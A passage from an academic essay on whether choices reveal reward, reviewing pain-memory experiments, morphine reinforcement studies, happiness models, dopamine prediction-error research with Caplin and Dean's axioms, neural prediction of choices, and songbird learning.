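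Economists ignored experienced utility because they thought that nobody could measure a private feeling, and that nobody needed to, since rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. On measurement, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin point out that loudness and warmth are private too, and psychologists have measured them for decades. People's ratings of loudness rise with the physical intensity of a sound in a regular way that is similar from person to person. The same is true of the pleasantness of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Whether people choose the experiences they will enjoy can be tested by experiment.

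### Adding up moments

An experience such as a holiday or a visit to the dentist lasts for many moments, so rating the whole experience requires combining the ratings of its moments. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call the rating of a single moment *instant utility* and propose three rules for calculating the total.

- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
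- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that a way of ranking experiences obeys these rules if and only if it ranks them by

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and is zero when u is zero. If equal steps on the rating scale stand for equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and the total is simply the area under the curve. Ten minutes at +3 followed by five minutes at −4 then come to 30 − 20 = 10.

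The third rule is the most demanding. A strenuous walk may be pleasant after a morning at the computer but miserable after a morning of tennis, so it seems wrong to give the walk a fixed total. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reply that the rule applies to feelings, not activities. If tennis spoils the walk, the ratings during the walk will be lower. This is a good answer if a rating of 3 means the same thing whatever the person did that morning.

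The rules are a standard for judging how good an experience was when feelings are what matters. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin don't claim that people follow the rules, and they say explicitly that they don't endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern everything we do. To test whether people choose what feels best, we need only a modest consequence of the first two rules, that adding pain to the end of a painful experience can't make it better.

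### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand and kept it there for another 30 seconds, while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C. Half the students did the short trial first. All the students used a dial throughout both trials to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

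Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial. None of them would have if they had been trying to minimise their pain, because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and then 30 seconds more. Average discomfort after 60 seconds was almost the same in both trials (8.4 in the short one and 8.3 in the long one). It fell by an average of 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds, but the water was still distinctly unpleasant.

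Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by how people remember pain. People seem to judge a past experience by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and to give little weight to how long it lasted. For 21 of the students, discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. The table is based on the assumptions that their discomfort was at its worst at 8.5 and that it fell steadily.

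| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Last moment | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Average of worst and last | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Discomfort added after 60 seconds (points × seconds) | 0 | About 194 |

Seventeen of these 21 students chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement as the water warmed, so their two averages were nearly equal, and only five of them chose the long trial. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, which might have drawn attention to the better ending, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial.

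The choice seems to have had no hidden benefit that would make it sensible. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that all the participants took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to, and that relief was greater after the short trial. Most students also knew which trial had been longer, and one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

After choosing, the students compared the two trials, and most said that the long one had caused less discomfort overall. These comparisons matched their choices closely, with a correlation of 0.80, but the students may have adjusted them to fit what they had just chosen. The dial readings are better evidence because the students gave them before they knew there would be a choice.

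Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern of memory in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but the later rating had a correlation of only 0.03 with duration, compared with 0.67 with the average discomfort at the worst and final moments. In a randomised trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place in half of them for about an extra minute. That minute was uncomfortable, but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. These findings are about memory, but the cold-water experiment shows that such memories can also lead people to choose more pain.

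Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin conclude that "decisions maximise utility" is not a tautology, because it can be proved false. This is true of experienced utility. But the long trial had the higher decision utility because the students chose it, whatever the dial readings were.

### Working for a dose that felt like placebo

The students remembered the long trial as less unpleasant, but in a study of morphine, people worked for a drug that they did not report feeling. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, recruited five volunteers who had previously injected heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times, with a brief light after every hundred presses. The injection contained placebo or a dose of morphine, and each dose was available for a week. The volunteers also reported how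 much they liked the drug, whether they could detect it and what they thought it was.

| Injection | Did volunteers keep working for it? | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | No | Used for comparison |
| 3.75 mg | Four of five did | No different from placebo |
| 7.5 mg and 15 mg | All five did | Inconsistent |
| 30 mg | All five did | Liked it and identified it as "dope" |

The lowest dose was a reinforcer for four volunteers, since they kept pressing for it but not for placebo. If they worked for it because it felt good, their reports should also have differed between the dose and placebo. Inferring that the dose must have felt slightly good because they pressed the lever 3,000 times repeats the circular argument. A better reply is that with only five people, the questionnaires could have missed a faint effect. But the feeling would have to be too faint for the volunteers to report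 and still pleasant enough for them to press 3,000 times to get it.

The low dose was probably a fairly weak incentive. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers* (Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, 2000), five opioid users could work for either morphine or money, and they worked harder for larger doses. When the researchers raised the pay for each completed set of presses from $1 to $2, the users worked less for the smallest dose that had kept them working, but not for the largest.

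Reported feelings can also match choices on average but not person by person. In *Drug preferences in humans*, volunteers chose a small dose of amphetamine over placebo and reported its usual effects. But these reported effects did not correlate with how strongly people preferred the drug. If the feelings explained the choices, people who reported stronger effects should generally have chosen the drug more often.

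### What happiness ratings follow

A gap between reports and choices is interesting only if the reports measure something, since random numbers would also differ from people's choices. So it matters whether ratings vary systematically with what happens to people.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 and had them choose 150 times between a sure amount and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. They finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness had not risen. Their average rating was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

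What did predict the ratings was how recent results compared with expectations. In the model,

happiness = baseline + the sum over past choices of γⁿ × (a × sure amount + b × expected value + c × prediction error).

The number n is how many choices ago an event happened. The expected value is the average payoff of a gamble, and the prediction error is the actual payoff minus that average. The terms for the gamble are zero if the person took the sure amount, and the term for the sure amount is zero if they gambled. The number γ sets how quickly the effect of an event fades. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now. The model accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, and the same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a version on their phones.

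Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the experiment with 50 people after registering their main predictions. The model fitted about as well as before, and prediction errors again affected happiness more than expected values did. On a happiness scale from 0 to 100, the average weights were 14 points per euro for sure amounts, 6 for expected values and 15 for prediction errors. With these weights, receiving 40 cents from a gamble can raise or lower happiness, depending on how much the gamble was expected to pay.

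| Event | Expected value | Prediction error | Immediate change in happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a sure €0.40 | – | – | +5.6 |
| Gets €0.40 when the alternative was €0 | €0.20 | +€0.20 | +4.2 |
| Gets €0.40 when the alternative was €1.20 | €0.80 | −€0.40 | −1.2 |

So if reward means a good feeling, how rewarding 40 cents is depends on what the person expected. With these weights, a sure €1 adds 14 points of happiness and a gamble worth €2 on average adds only 12, because prediction errors average out to zero over many fair gambles. Someone who cared only about feeling happy during the experiment should take the sure €1, giving up €1 on average. The weights come from ratings, not choices, so comparing this prediction with what people choose would be a fair test.

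In the replication, however, several rival models fitted the ratings about as well as the original model, and for a fifth of the participants the best-fitting model used only the payoffs and left out expectations.

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, revised the account. They had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. Each car's prize varied at random and was shown on the screen, but people had to learn its chance of winning from experience. Their choices depended on both the prize and the chance. Their happiness depended mainly on whether they won and how surprising the result was. A model that included the size of the prize in the prediction error explained their happiness less well.

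Feeling and choice also differed when the car less likely to win was the better bet because its prize was larger. People chose that car 61% of the time when the chances were stable, and 76% of the time when the better car kept changing. According to the model of their happiness, they would have felt better on average if they had backed the likelier winner. The researchers had told them to earn as many points as possible, which explains their choices better than their feelings do.

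Reports of feelings can also predict choices made in a different task. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how people's happiness changed when they received more or less than a partner. The relative size of these two effects predicted how much money the same people shared in a separate game. This is evidence that feelings bear on choice, and it isn't circular because the feelings were not inferred from the choices they predicted.

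### How far to trust a report

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that we can learn from reports only if we assume something about how people report their feelings. But we can check whether other evidence supports the assumption. Fifty-three of the colonoscopy patients gave no ratings during the procedure, and an observer estimated their discomfort every minute instead. The average of the observer's worst and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later judgements. Researchers can also look for physical signs of pleasure, such as facial expressions.

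A more specific worry is that people may not be rating pleasure. Dercon, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Common psychiatric treatments alter affective dynamics*, asked 935 people to rate their happiness, confidence or engagement during a learning task. A version of the happiness model extended to allow for gradual drift fitted all three about equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that a rating measures pleasure. Someone who has just won may report being happy partly because they think they are doing well. Rutledge and colleagues had partly addressed this worry by keeping total earnings on the screen. Recent outcomes still accounted for the ratings, so people weren't just reporting their total, but they might have been reporting their recent success.

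People are worse at predicting their feelings than at reporting them as they happen. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe two systematic errors in these predictions. People underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. However, a person's forecast may correctly explain their choice even if the forecast is wrong.

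### Feeling as a common scale

Many psychologists and philosophers think that feelings guide choice more generally, a view Carruthers (2023) describes in *On Valence*. *Valence* is the good or bad aspect of a feeling, negative in grief and toothache and positive in joy. When people choose intuitively, they imagine each option, react to it, and generally pick the one with the highest overall valence unless it conflicts with a goal they already have. Partly separate brain networks handle good and bad feelings, but people can still weigh one against the other. Valence is therefore a common scale for comparing options as different as a swim and a sandwich.

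Whether this amounts to hedonism depends on what valence is about. On one theory, a pleasant feeling is an instruction to get more of that very experience. If that's right and all decisions rest on valence, everyone is always seeking experiences for themselves. Carruthers argues instead that valence represents how good or bad something in the world is. Someone who meets a bear feels that the bear is bad and wants to get away from the bear. Likewise, a dying father may feel good at the thought of his children being well off. On Carruthers's theory, the feeling is about the children, so acting on it isn't the same as seeking his own comfort.

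Carruthers supports this by pointing out that people stare at gruesome accidents. If an unpleasant feeling were an instruction to have less of the experience, we would expect them to look away. But the sight of something very bad is useful information, so it makes sense that people pay attention to it. Carruthers doubts that introspection can settle the matter, because both theories imply that people will judge the accident to be bad and feel moved to respond.

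The common-scale view fits the cold-water experiment well. When the students imagined repeating each trial, they would have drawn on their memories, and the long trial had left the better memory. The long trial felt worse overall, so the claim that people choose what feels best is false if it refers to the experience itself, but it may be true if it refers to how the thought of each trial felt when the students chose. An experimenter could test this second version by asking people to rate how the thought of each trial feels before telling them that they will have a choice. If many people then choose the trial whose thought they rated as worse, the second version is false too.

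The morphine result is harder to accommodate. Carruthers holds that valence can be unconscious and that people can have urges to act that are separate from valence. Either could explain why the volunteers worked for a dose they didn't report feeling. Both ideas are reasonable, but someone who uses them freely can explain any result, by citing valence when a person reports pleasure and unconscious valence or an urge when they don't. "It felt best" would then no longer be about anything the person feels, and their reports could not count against it. To keep the claim testable, researchers need a sign of valence that doesn't depend on reports or choices. Carruthers points to activity in particular brain areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes.

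## Brain recordings that predict choice

The firing of dopamine neurons might be a sign of reward that depends on neither reports nor choices. *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) describes an experiment from the 1990s in which a thirsty monkey heard a tone and received fruit juice shortly afterwards. At first the neurons fired when the juice came and did not respond to the tone. Once the monkey had learned that the tone meant juice, the neurons fired at the tone instead. If the experimenters then played the tone but withheld the juice, firing fell below its usual level when the juice should have come.

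The juice was presumably as good after learning as before, so these results were hard to reconcile with the view, held by many researchers, that dopamine measured how good an experience was. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) argued that the neurons signalled the prediction error of reinforcement learning. The formula from the gym example shows why. Suppose that juice has a reward of 1, γ is 1, and the tone comes without warning.

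| Event | Error before learning | Error after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Juice comes | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice fails to come | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The errors match the firing in every row. The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* lists two dozen studies in support of this account.

If dopamine carries a prediction error, researchers might be able to infer the reward from it without watching what the animal chooses. But the reward of 1 in the table is an assumption. The experimenters gave the monkey juice because thirsty monkeys work for it.

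In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) argues that physics and chemistry can't define reward because no organ has receptors for it, the way the eye has receptors for light. He therefore defines rewards by the behaviour they produce, as "anything that makes an individual come back for more". He includes pleasure among the functions of reward but considers it very hard to measure, especially in animals. That leaves subjective value, which researchers infer from choices.

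Schultz also argues that finding neurons that track this value confirms that the concept is valid. The finding does show that something in the brain varies with preference, which might not have been true. But if a researcher picks out neurons because their firing matches a monkey's choices, that firing isn't independent evidence of why the monkey made those choices.

In most studies, researchers avoid part of this problem by assuming that reward rises in proportion to the amount of something good, such as juice or money. They use a learning model to estimate what the subject expected, calculate a prediction error for each trial, and look for brain activity that correlates with it. Caplin and Dean object that this tests several assumptions at once. If the learning model is wrong, dopamine could fail the test even if it carries a perfect prediction error. Someone who thinks that dopamine signals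 *salience* (how striking an event is) could also keep adjusting the definition of salience until it fit the data.

The correlations may not distinguish the hypotheses. When Caplin and Dean simulated one published experiment, the prediction error followed almost the same path as the reward, so a brain area that only registered each payment would have looked like one that signals prediction errors.

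### Letting the recordings define reward

Caplin and Dean take their approach from the theory of revealed preference, which tests for an unseen utility by checking whether choices are consistent. They ask what pattern dopamine activity must follow if it responds to the gap between an unseen reward and an unseen expectation, without assuming that juice or money is rewarding. If no assignment of rewards and expectations fits the recordings, the hypothesis is false however one defines reward.

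In the simplest case, a person holds a lottery ticket and finds out which of two prizes it brings. Researchers record how much dopamine each prize releases when it comes from each lottery. For the hypothesis to hold, it must be possible to assign a reward to each prize and a predicted reward to each lottery so that dopamine release depends only on these two numbers, rising with the prize's reward and falling with the lottery's predicted reward. Dopamine release must also be the same whenever people get exactly what they expected, whether that was good or bad.

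Caplin and Dean prove that with two prizes, such numbers exist if and only if the recordings satisfy three axioms.

- *Coherent prize dominance.* If winning releases more dopamine than losing in one lottery, it does so in every lottery that could bring either result.
- *Coherent lottery dominance.* If winning releases more dopamine when it comes from one lottery than from another, losing does too.
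- *No surprise equivalence.* A certain win and a certain loss release the same amount.

The table gives invented recordings for lotteries in which a person wins or loses $5. The first row satisfies all three axioms, and each of the others breaks one.

| Recordings | Win, 25% chance of winning | Loss, 25% chance of winning | Win, 75% chance of winning | Loss, 75% chance of winning | Certain win | Certain loss |
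|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy all three | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Break prize dominance | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Break lottery dominance | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Break no surprise equivalence | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

In the second row, winning seems better than losing when the chance of winning is 25% and worse when it is 75%, so no fixed reward for winning can fit both results. In the third row, the wins imply that the person expected less from the 25% lottery, while the losses imply that they expected more. In the last row, a certain win still releases more dopamine than a certain loss, as we would expect if dopamine measured the reward itself.

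The axioms also rule out the possibility that dopamine signals salience. Suppose one lottery gives a 1% chance of winning and another a 99% chance. Winning is the striking result in the first lottery, and losing is in the second. If dopamine signalled salience, winning would release more dopamine than losing in the first lottery and less in the second, which would violate coherent prize dominance.

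This does test the whole family of prediction-error models, but the test is weak in two respects. A brain area whose activity never changed would satisfy all three axioms, because one could give every prize and every lottery the same reward. That solution is as useless as a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour, so researchers also have to show that the activity varies. An area that always responded more to losing $5 than to winning it could also pass, and the method would then assign the higher "reward" to losing. The axioms can show that a signal is a prediction error about some quantity, but not that the quantity is good for the person.

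Caplin and Dean also describe stricter versions of the hypothesis. In one, dopamine depends on the numerical difference between the reward and the predicted reward. In another, the predicted reward of a lottery is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. A researcher can test the loose version and then add these requirements one at a time to find out how much structure the recordings support. With more than two prizes, even the loose version needs further axioms.

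### What the recordings showed

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) reports an early test on people. Fourteen volunteers gambled in a brain scanner, and the researchers dropped two for moving too much. Each volunteer had $100 to gamble and could win or lose $5 on a trial, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning. The scanner could not measure dopamine, so the researchers measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain on which dopamine neurons act strongly.

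The activity satisfied the axioms, and Caplin described the rewards and expectations inferred from it as "sensible". But the researchers pooled the data as if they came from one person, so the result might not hold for each volunteer. Caplin also noted that the overall response might combine two signals that differed in timing and size.

*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) applied the axioms to more brain regions. Activity satisfied the axioms in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex. Activity in the anterior insula violated them, so it could not be a prediction error under any definition of reward. Further analysis suggested that the anterior insula might respond to salience instead.

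The failure makes the passes more convincing because it shows that real data can violate the axioms. But the axiom of no surprise equivalence requires two responses to be equal, and a noisy scan will often miss a real difference, so a pass on that axiom is strong evidence only if the measurements are precise.

In *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012) applied the same criteria to magnetic recordings, which have much finer timing than blood-flow scans. They wanted to find out when prediction-error signals appear after a gambler learns the result.

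Hart and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens symmetrically encodes a reward prediction error term*, measured dopamine directly, using fine carbon electrodes implanted in rats. The rats made choices that were rewarded with different probabilities. Dopamine release satisfied the axioms and represented good and bad surprises on a similar scale. Researchers had doubted that dopamine could represent both on a similar scale, because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and have little room to fire less. The commentary *Neuroeconomics* (2014) likewise reports that dopamine met the necessary and sufficient conditions for encoding a reward prediction error.

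These results change where the risk of circularity lies. If "reward" means whatever number makes dopamine a prediction error, then "dopamine responds to unexpected reward" is true by definition of any recordings that satisfy the axioms. It could still be false that these numbers have anything to do with what people want or enjoy. Caplin himself asked whether the numbers are "rewards" in the usual sense and whether they would agree with behaviour or with obviously rewarding events.

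One test is to estimate preferences separately from brain activity and from behaviour, then compare the results. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, a project description from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, proposes such a test with people and lotteries. In a behavioural pilot with 55 people, valuations closely followed the chance of winning when two lotteries offered the same prizes, so estimating preferences from behaviour seems workable. Brain scans would then show whether activity in the ventral (lower) striatum implies the same beliefs and preferences as behaviour does.

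*Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior* makes a comparison of this kind in rats, using recordings from a brain region that responds when a reward arrives. The researchers fitted a curve to each neuron's activity to estimate how the rat's preference between two rewards shifted during a session, and fitted the same kind of curve to the rat's choices. The two estimates generally agreed, even about the point at which the rat was indifferent between the rewards. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the neural estimate came from responses to rewards the rat had received, while the other came from its choices.

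### Predicting choices from people who are not choosing

A stronger demonstration would be to record the brain before anyone has a choice to make, and then predict the choice. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, scanned people who only looked at snack foods. The same people later chose between pairs of snacks, and the researchers used the scans to predict their choices.

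Smith and colleagues used brain scans to predict choices by the same person. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Random Utility* that these predictions were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to some of the choices and tested it on others they had held back. They did this because a scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, far more than the number of choices, so some volumes will match any set of choices by luck. The fitting method also penalised the formula for using many volumes, so it used only some of them.

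The method used one set of choices to calibrate its interpretation of the brain scans, then used the scans to predict different choices.

An earlier experiment by Levy and colleagues (2011) avoided this kind of fitting. People in a scanner saw 20 consumer goods, one at a time over about an hour. The researchers had already used an independent sample to pick out regions of the medial prefrontal cortex and striatum, and they ranked the goods by the activity each produced there. Afterwards, the participants chose between every possible pair twice. The researchers predicted that people would choose whichever good in the pair had produced more activity.

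The predictions were right 56% of the time, and 83% of the time for the goods furthest apart in the ranking. The last column of the table shows how many answers someone would need to know to do equally well if they guessed the rest.

| Basis of prediction | Correct | Equivalent share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0% |
| Levy and colleagues, all pairs | 56% | 12% |
| Smith and colleagues, same person | 61% | 22% |
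| Levy and colleagues, goods furthest apart | 83% | 66% |
| The person's own earlier choice from the same pair | 91% | 81% |

The last row comes from the participants in Levy's experiment, who changed their minds in 9.3% of the pairs they saw again. Asking them once would have predicted their choices much better than scanning them did.

Webb and colleagues reanalysed Levy's data and found that measurement error explained much of the poor performance. The error matters more when researchers use brain activity to predict behaviour than when they do the reverse. In a simple straight-line model,

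estimated effect = true effect × A ÷ (A + M),

where A is how much the activity really varies between goods, M is how much the measurement error varies, and both are variances. If the error varies three times as much as the activity, the estimated effect will be a quarter of the true one. A region that strongly influences choice can then seem hardly to matter. Webb and colleagues could correct for part of this, partly because each participant had made every choice twice.

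Even with an adjustment for how far apart the measurements were, the scans predicted choices barely as well as the price of the goods and ratings of their quality. But adding the scans to price and quality improved the predictions, so the brain activity contained some information that price and quality did not.

People who look at a snack in a scanner are probably already deciding, to some extent, whether they want it. But participants in Levy's experiment saw each item alone, so they could not have been choosing between the two items in a later pair. For the activity to predict those choices, it must have put different goods on a roughly common scale, and that scale must have lasted for an hour. This supports the neuroeconomists' claim that the brain assigns comparable values to options.

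Brain activity that predicts which snack a person will choose might reflect attention rather than how good the snack would taste. People might look harder at familiar brands and also choose them more often, in which case activity that reflects attention would predict their choices. A researcher could check by making an unwanted item flash or move. If the activity rises and people still don't choose the item, the activity reflects attention at least partly.

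### A reward that comes from a memory

Researchers expected juice, snacks and money to be rewarding before they recorded any brain activity. Songbirds are different because each bird learns the standard for a good performance. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises on his own, without food rewards, until he can reproduce it. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that such a learner must somehow construct an internal reward function that represents good performance.

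Gadagkar and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested whether dopamine neurons respond to such a standard. While an adult finch sang, a computer sometimes played a sound over one syllable, so the bird heard his song distorted. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when the syllable was undistorted at a point in the song where distortion was common. A prediction error would produce both responses, since the song had gone worse or better than the bird could expect.

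*A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from an area that sends signals to the dopamine neurons. The area responded quickly to disruptive sounds while the bird was singing, but not to the same sounds when he was silent, which is a reason to doubt that he simply dislikes the noise. Damage to this area also left birds much worse at learning songs.

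In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (2025), Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine in undisturbed young finches. They measured it in Area X, a brain region that finches need for learning to sing. More dopamine followed when a finch sang a syllable in a way that was closer to the syllable's eventual adult form.

That comparison has a weakness, because it uses the bird's own later song as the standard. If dopamine strengthens whatever the bird has just sung, then versions that happen to get more dopamine will become more common, and the adult song will resemble them even if they were no better at first. Comparing the bird's attempts with the tutor's song avoids this. The researcher can record the tutor before the young bird starts to practise, then score each attempt against the recording. If dopamine follows that score, then the reward can be defined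 without referring to the bird's choices or to what he later learns.

Other experiments suggest that the signal does contribute to learning. *A subcortical circuit linking the cerebellum to the basal ganglia* describes the prediction error that reaches the song region as necessary and sufficient to drive song learning. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, a review, reports that young finches copied their tutor poorly after researchers depleted dopamine in Area X. However, *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* concludes from work on Bengalese finches that dopamine may also affect effort, and a bird that tries less might copy poorly even if he can still tell a good note from a bad one.

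The experiments on finch song suggest a way to test the claim that an activity with no apparent payoff is rewarding, rather than inferring it from the fact that someone keeps doing it. Suppose someone practises the guitar alone for an hour. If they are learning from an internal standard, a prediction-error signal should follow notes that come out better than usual, and a hidden device that distorts some of those notes should reverse the signal. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the guitarist enjoyed the hour, or whether they picked up the guitar because they expected to play good notes.

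### Rival accounts of dopamine

The prediction-error hypothesis has never had universal support. Some researchers have argued instead that dopamine signals salience, guides attention, or makes an object attractive without making it more enjoyable. More recent critics accept that dopamine activity often looks like a prediction error but question whether it is one.

Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals learn mainly by looking back from events to their causes. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay in The Transmitter by the head of the laboratory behind this proposal, uses the example of food poisoning. A person who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant searches their memory for a likely cause, settles on the restaurant, and avoids it afterward. On this account, dopamine marks an event as meaningful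 enough to trace back to a cause. In common experiments the resulting signal resembles a prediction error, so this account differs from the prediction-error account only in special cases.

One such case is a drop of sugar water that comes at random times. Nothing predicts the drop, so the prediction error should be large at the start and not grow. Jeong and colleagues found that the dopamine response in mice grew with experience, as their model predicts. A defender of prediction errors might say that the mice had come to like sugar water more, which would increase the reward, but would need evidence of this besides the dopamine, such as a change in how eagerly the mice licked.

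The essay also discusses dopamine "ramps", in which dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, even when the animal knows the task well. Under the original model, ramps should fade with practice, because a positive error late in the approach raises the value of the moments before it and so makes the error smaller on the next attempt, as in the gym example. Researchers have modified the model to produce lasting ramps, but the essay objects that different experiments now require different versions of the model, all called prediction error.

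According to the essay, the modifications are possible because the model doesn't specify how an animal divides the world into situations. A researcher who can choose the situations after seeing the data can make the model fit almost any data. Adding "having refused $4" to the description of an option creates the same problem. Some of the writer's colleagues said that the prediction-error model can't be falsified and is best treated as a way of thinking.

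Caplin and Dean's axioms are a partial answer, because activity in the anterior insula violated them, which ruled out the whole family of models for that region. But the axioms concern the moment when a prize arrives from a known lottery. They don't cover a gradual climb towards a reward, and they assume that rewards and beliefs stay the same over time, which is doubtful for an animal that is still learning. Passing the axioms also doesn't exclude a rival theory that makes the same predictions for lotteries. Caplin and Dean say that researchers can choose between equivalent theories only by finding a richer setting where their predictions differ.

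If the retrospective account is right, the brain still needs a quantity that makes some events matter more than others. Food must presumably score highly on it, but so must food poisoning. A high score would mean only that an event was worth explaining, so to say that one option was more rewarding than another, a researcher would also need to measure whether the animal treats the event as good or bad.

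Other experiments suggest that dopamine signals errors in predicting things that have no value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) used a procedure called sensory preconditioning. Rats first learn that one neutral cue predicts another. Researchers then pair the second cue with a reward, and finally test whether the rats respond to the first cue as if it also predicted the reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the reward. In the final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also reflected the value the rats had inferred.

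On this view, reward is one of several things that dopamine neurons help an animal predict. A burst of dopamine would then be poor evidence of reward, because a surprising light might also cause a burst. Someone could reply that information is rewarding too, but they would need evidence other than the dopamine, such as rats pressing a lever just to find out which light comes next.

Unpleasant events pose a different problem. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value* reports that bursts of white noise lowered rats' dopamine. A tone that predicted the noise came to lower it too. If dopamine signalled prediction errors, the effect should have shifted from the noise to the tone, but it shifted little. In one test, tones were followed by noise at either 80 or 96 decibels, one likely and the other unlikely, and dopamine fell by about the same amount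 whichever noise came. This last result could fit a prediction-error account if both noises were assigned the same reward. But if the rats turned out to avoid the louder noise more, the reward inferred from dopamine would not be the one that guides their choices.

Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, raise the most direct problem for the claim that people choose whatever is more rewarding. They trained mice to respond to sounds, and recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region towards the back of it. Dopamine there followed what they call an *action prediction error*, the difference between what an animal does and what it was expected to do. In its simplest form,

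error = 1 − (predicted chance of the action taken).

Suppose a mouse turns right whenever it hears a high note. If the predicted chance of that turn starts at zero and each error moves the prediction halfway to 1, the prediction rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.88, and the link between the note and the turn grows stronger each time. Reward doesn't appear in the calculation, so the mouse would become just as attached to turning right if doing so no longer brought a reward.

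Greenstreet and colleagues do not think this signal replaces the reward prediction error. Their models and experiments indicate that an animal can't learn to seek reward from this signal alone, because it reinforces whatever the animal already does. The mouse first learns which turn is rewarded through reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum, and action prediction errors then make that turn a stable habit. A reward quantity is therefore still needed, but it explains how the behaviour began better than it explains the trained mouse's choices.

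This lends some support to the idea of a creature of habit, which choices alone could not distinguish from a maximiser. If a signal like the one in mice also operates in people, a man who has gone to the gym at seven every morning for ten years may be going today mainly because he has gone so often before. We could test this by closing the gym's sauna, which he enjoys. If he then expects to enjoy the gym less than staying in bed, but keeps going for months, "it was more rewarding" is probably the wrong explanation.

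## Brain interventions that separate wanting, liking and learning

Recordings can show that a brain signal accompanies a choice, but not that it helps cause the choice. The same recordings can also fit several theories, as Berridge and Robinson (1998) pointed out in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*. For example, dopamine neurons often fire before an animal gets its food, which could mean that the animal is predicting the food, that the cue for the food attracts the animal, or that the cue already gives it some pleasure.

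Interventions can help separate these possibilities. If a signal is the reward that explains an animal's choices, producing it artificially while changing nothing else should change what the animal does later.

### A current that rats work for

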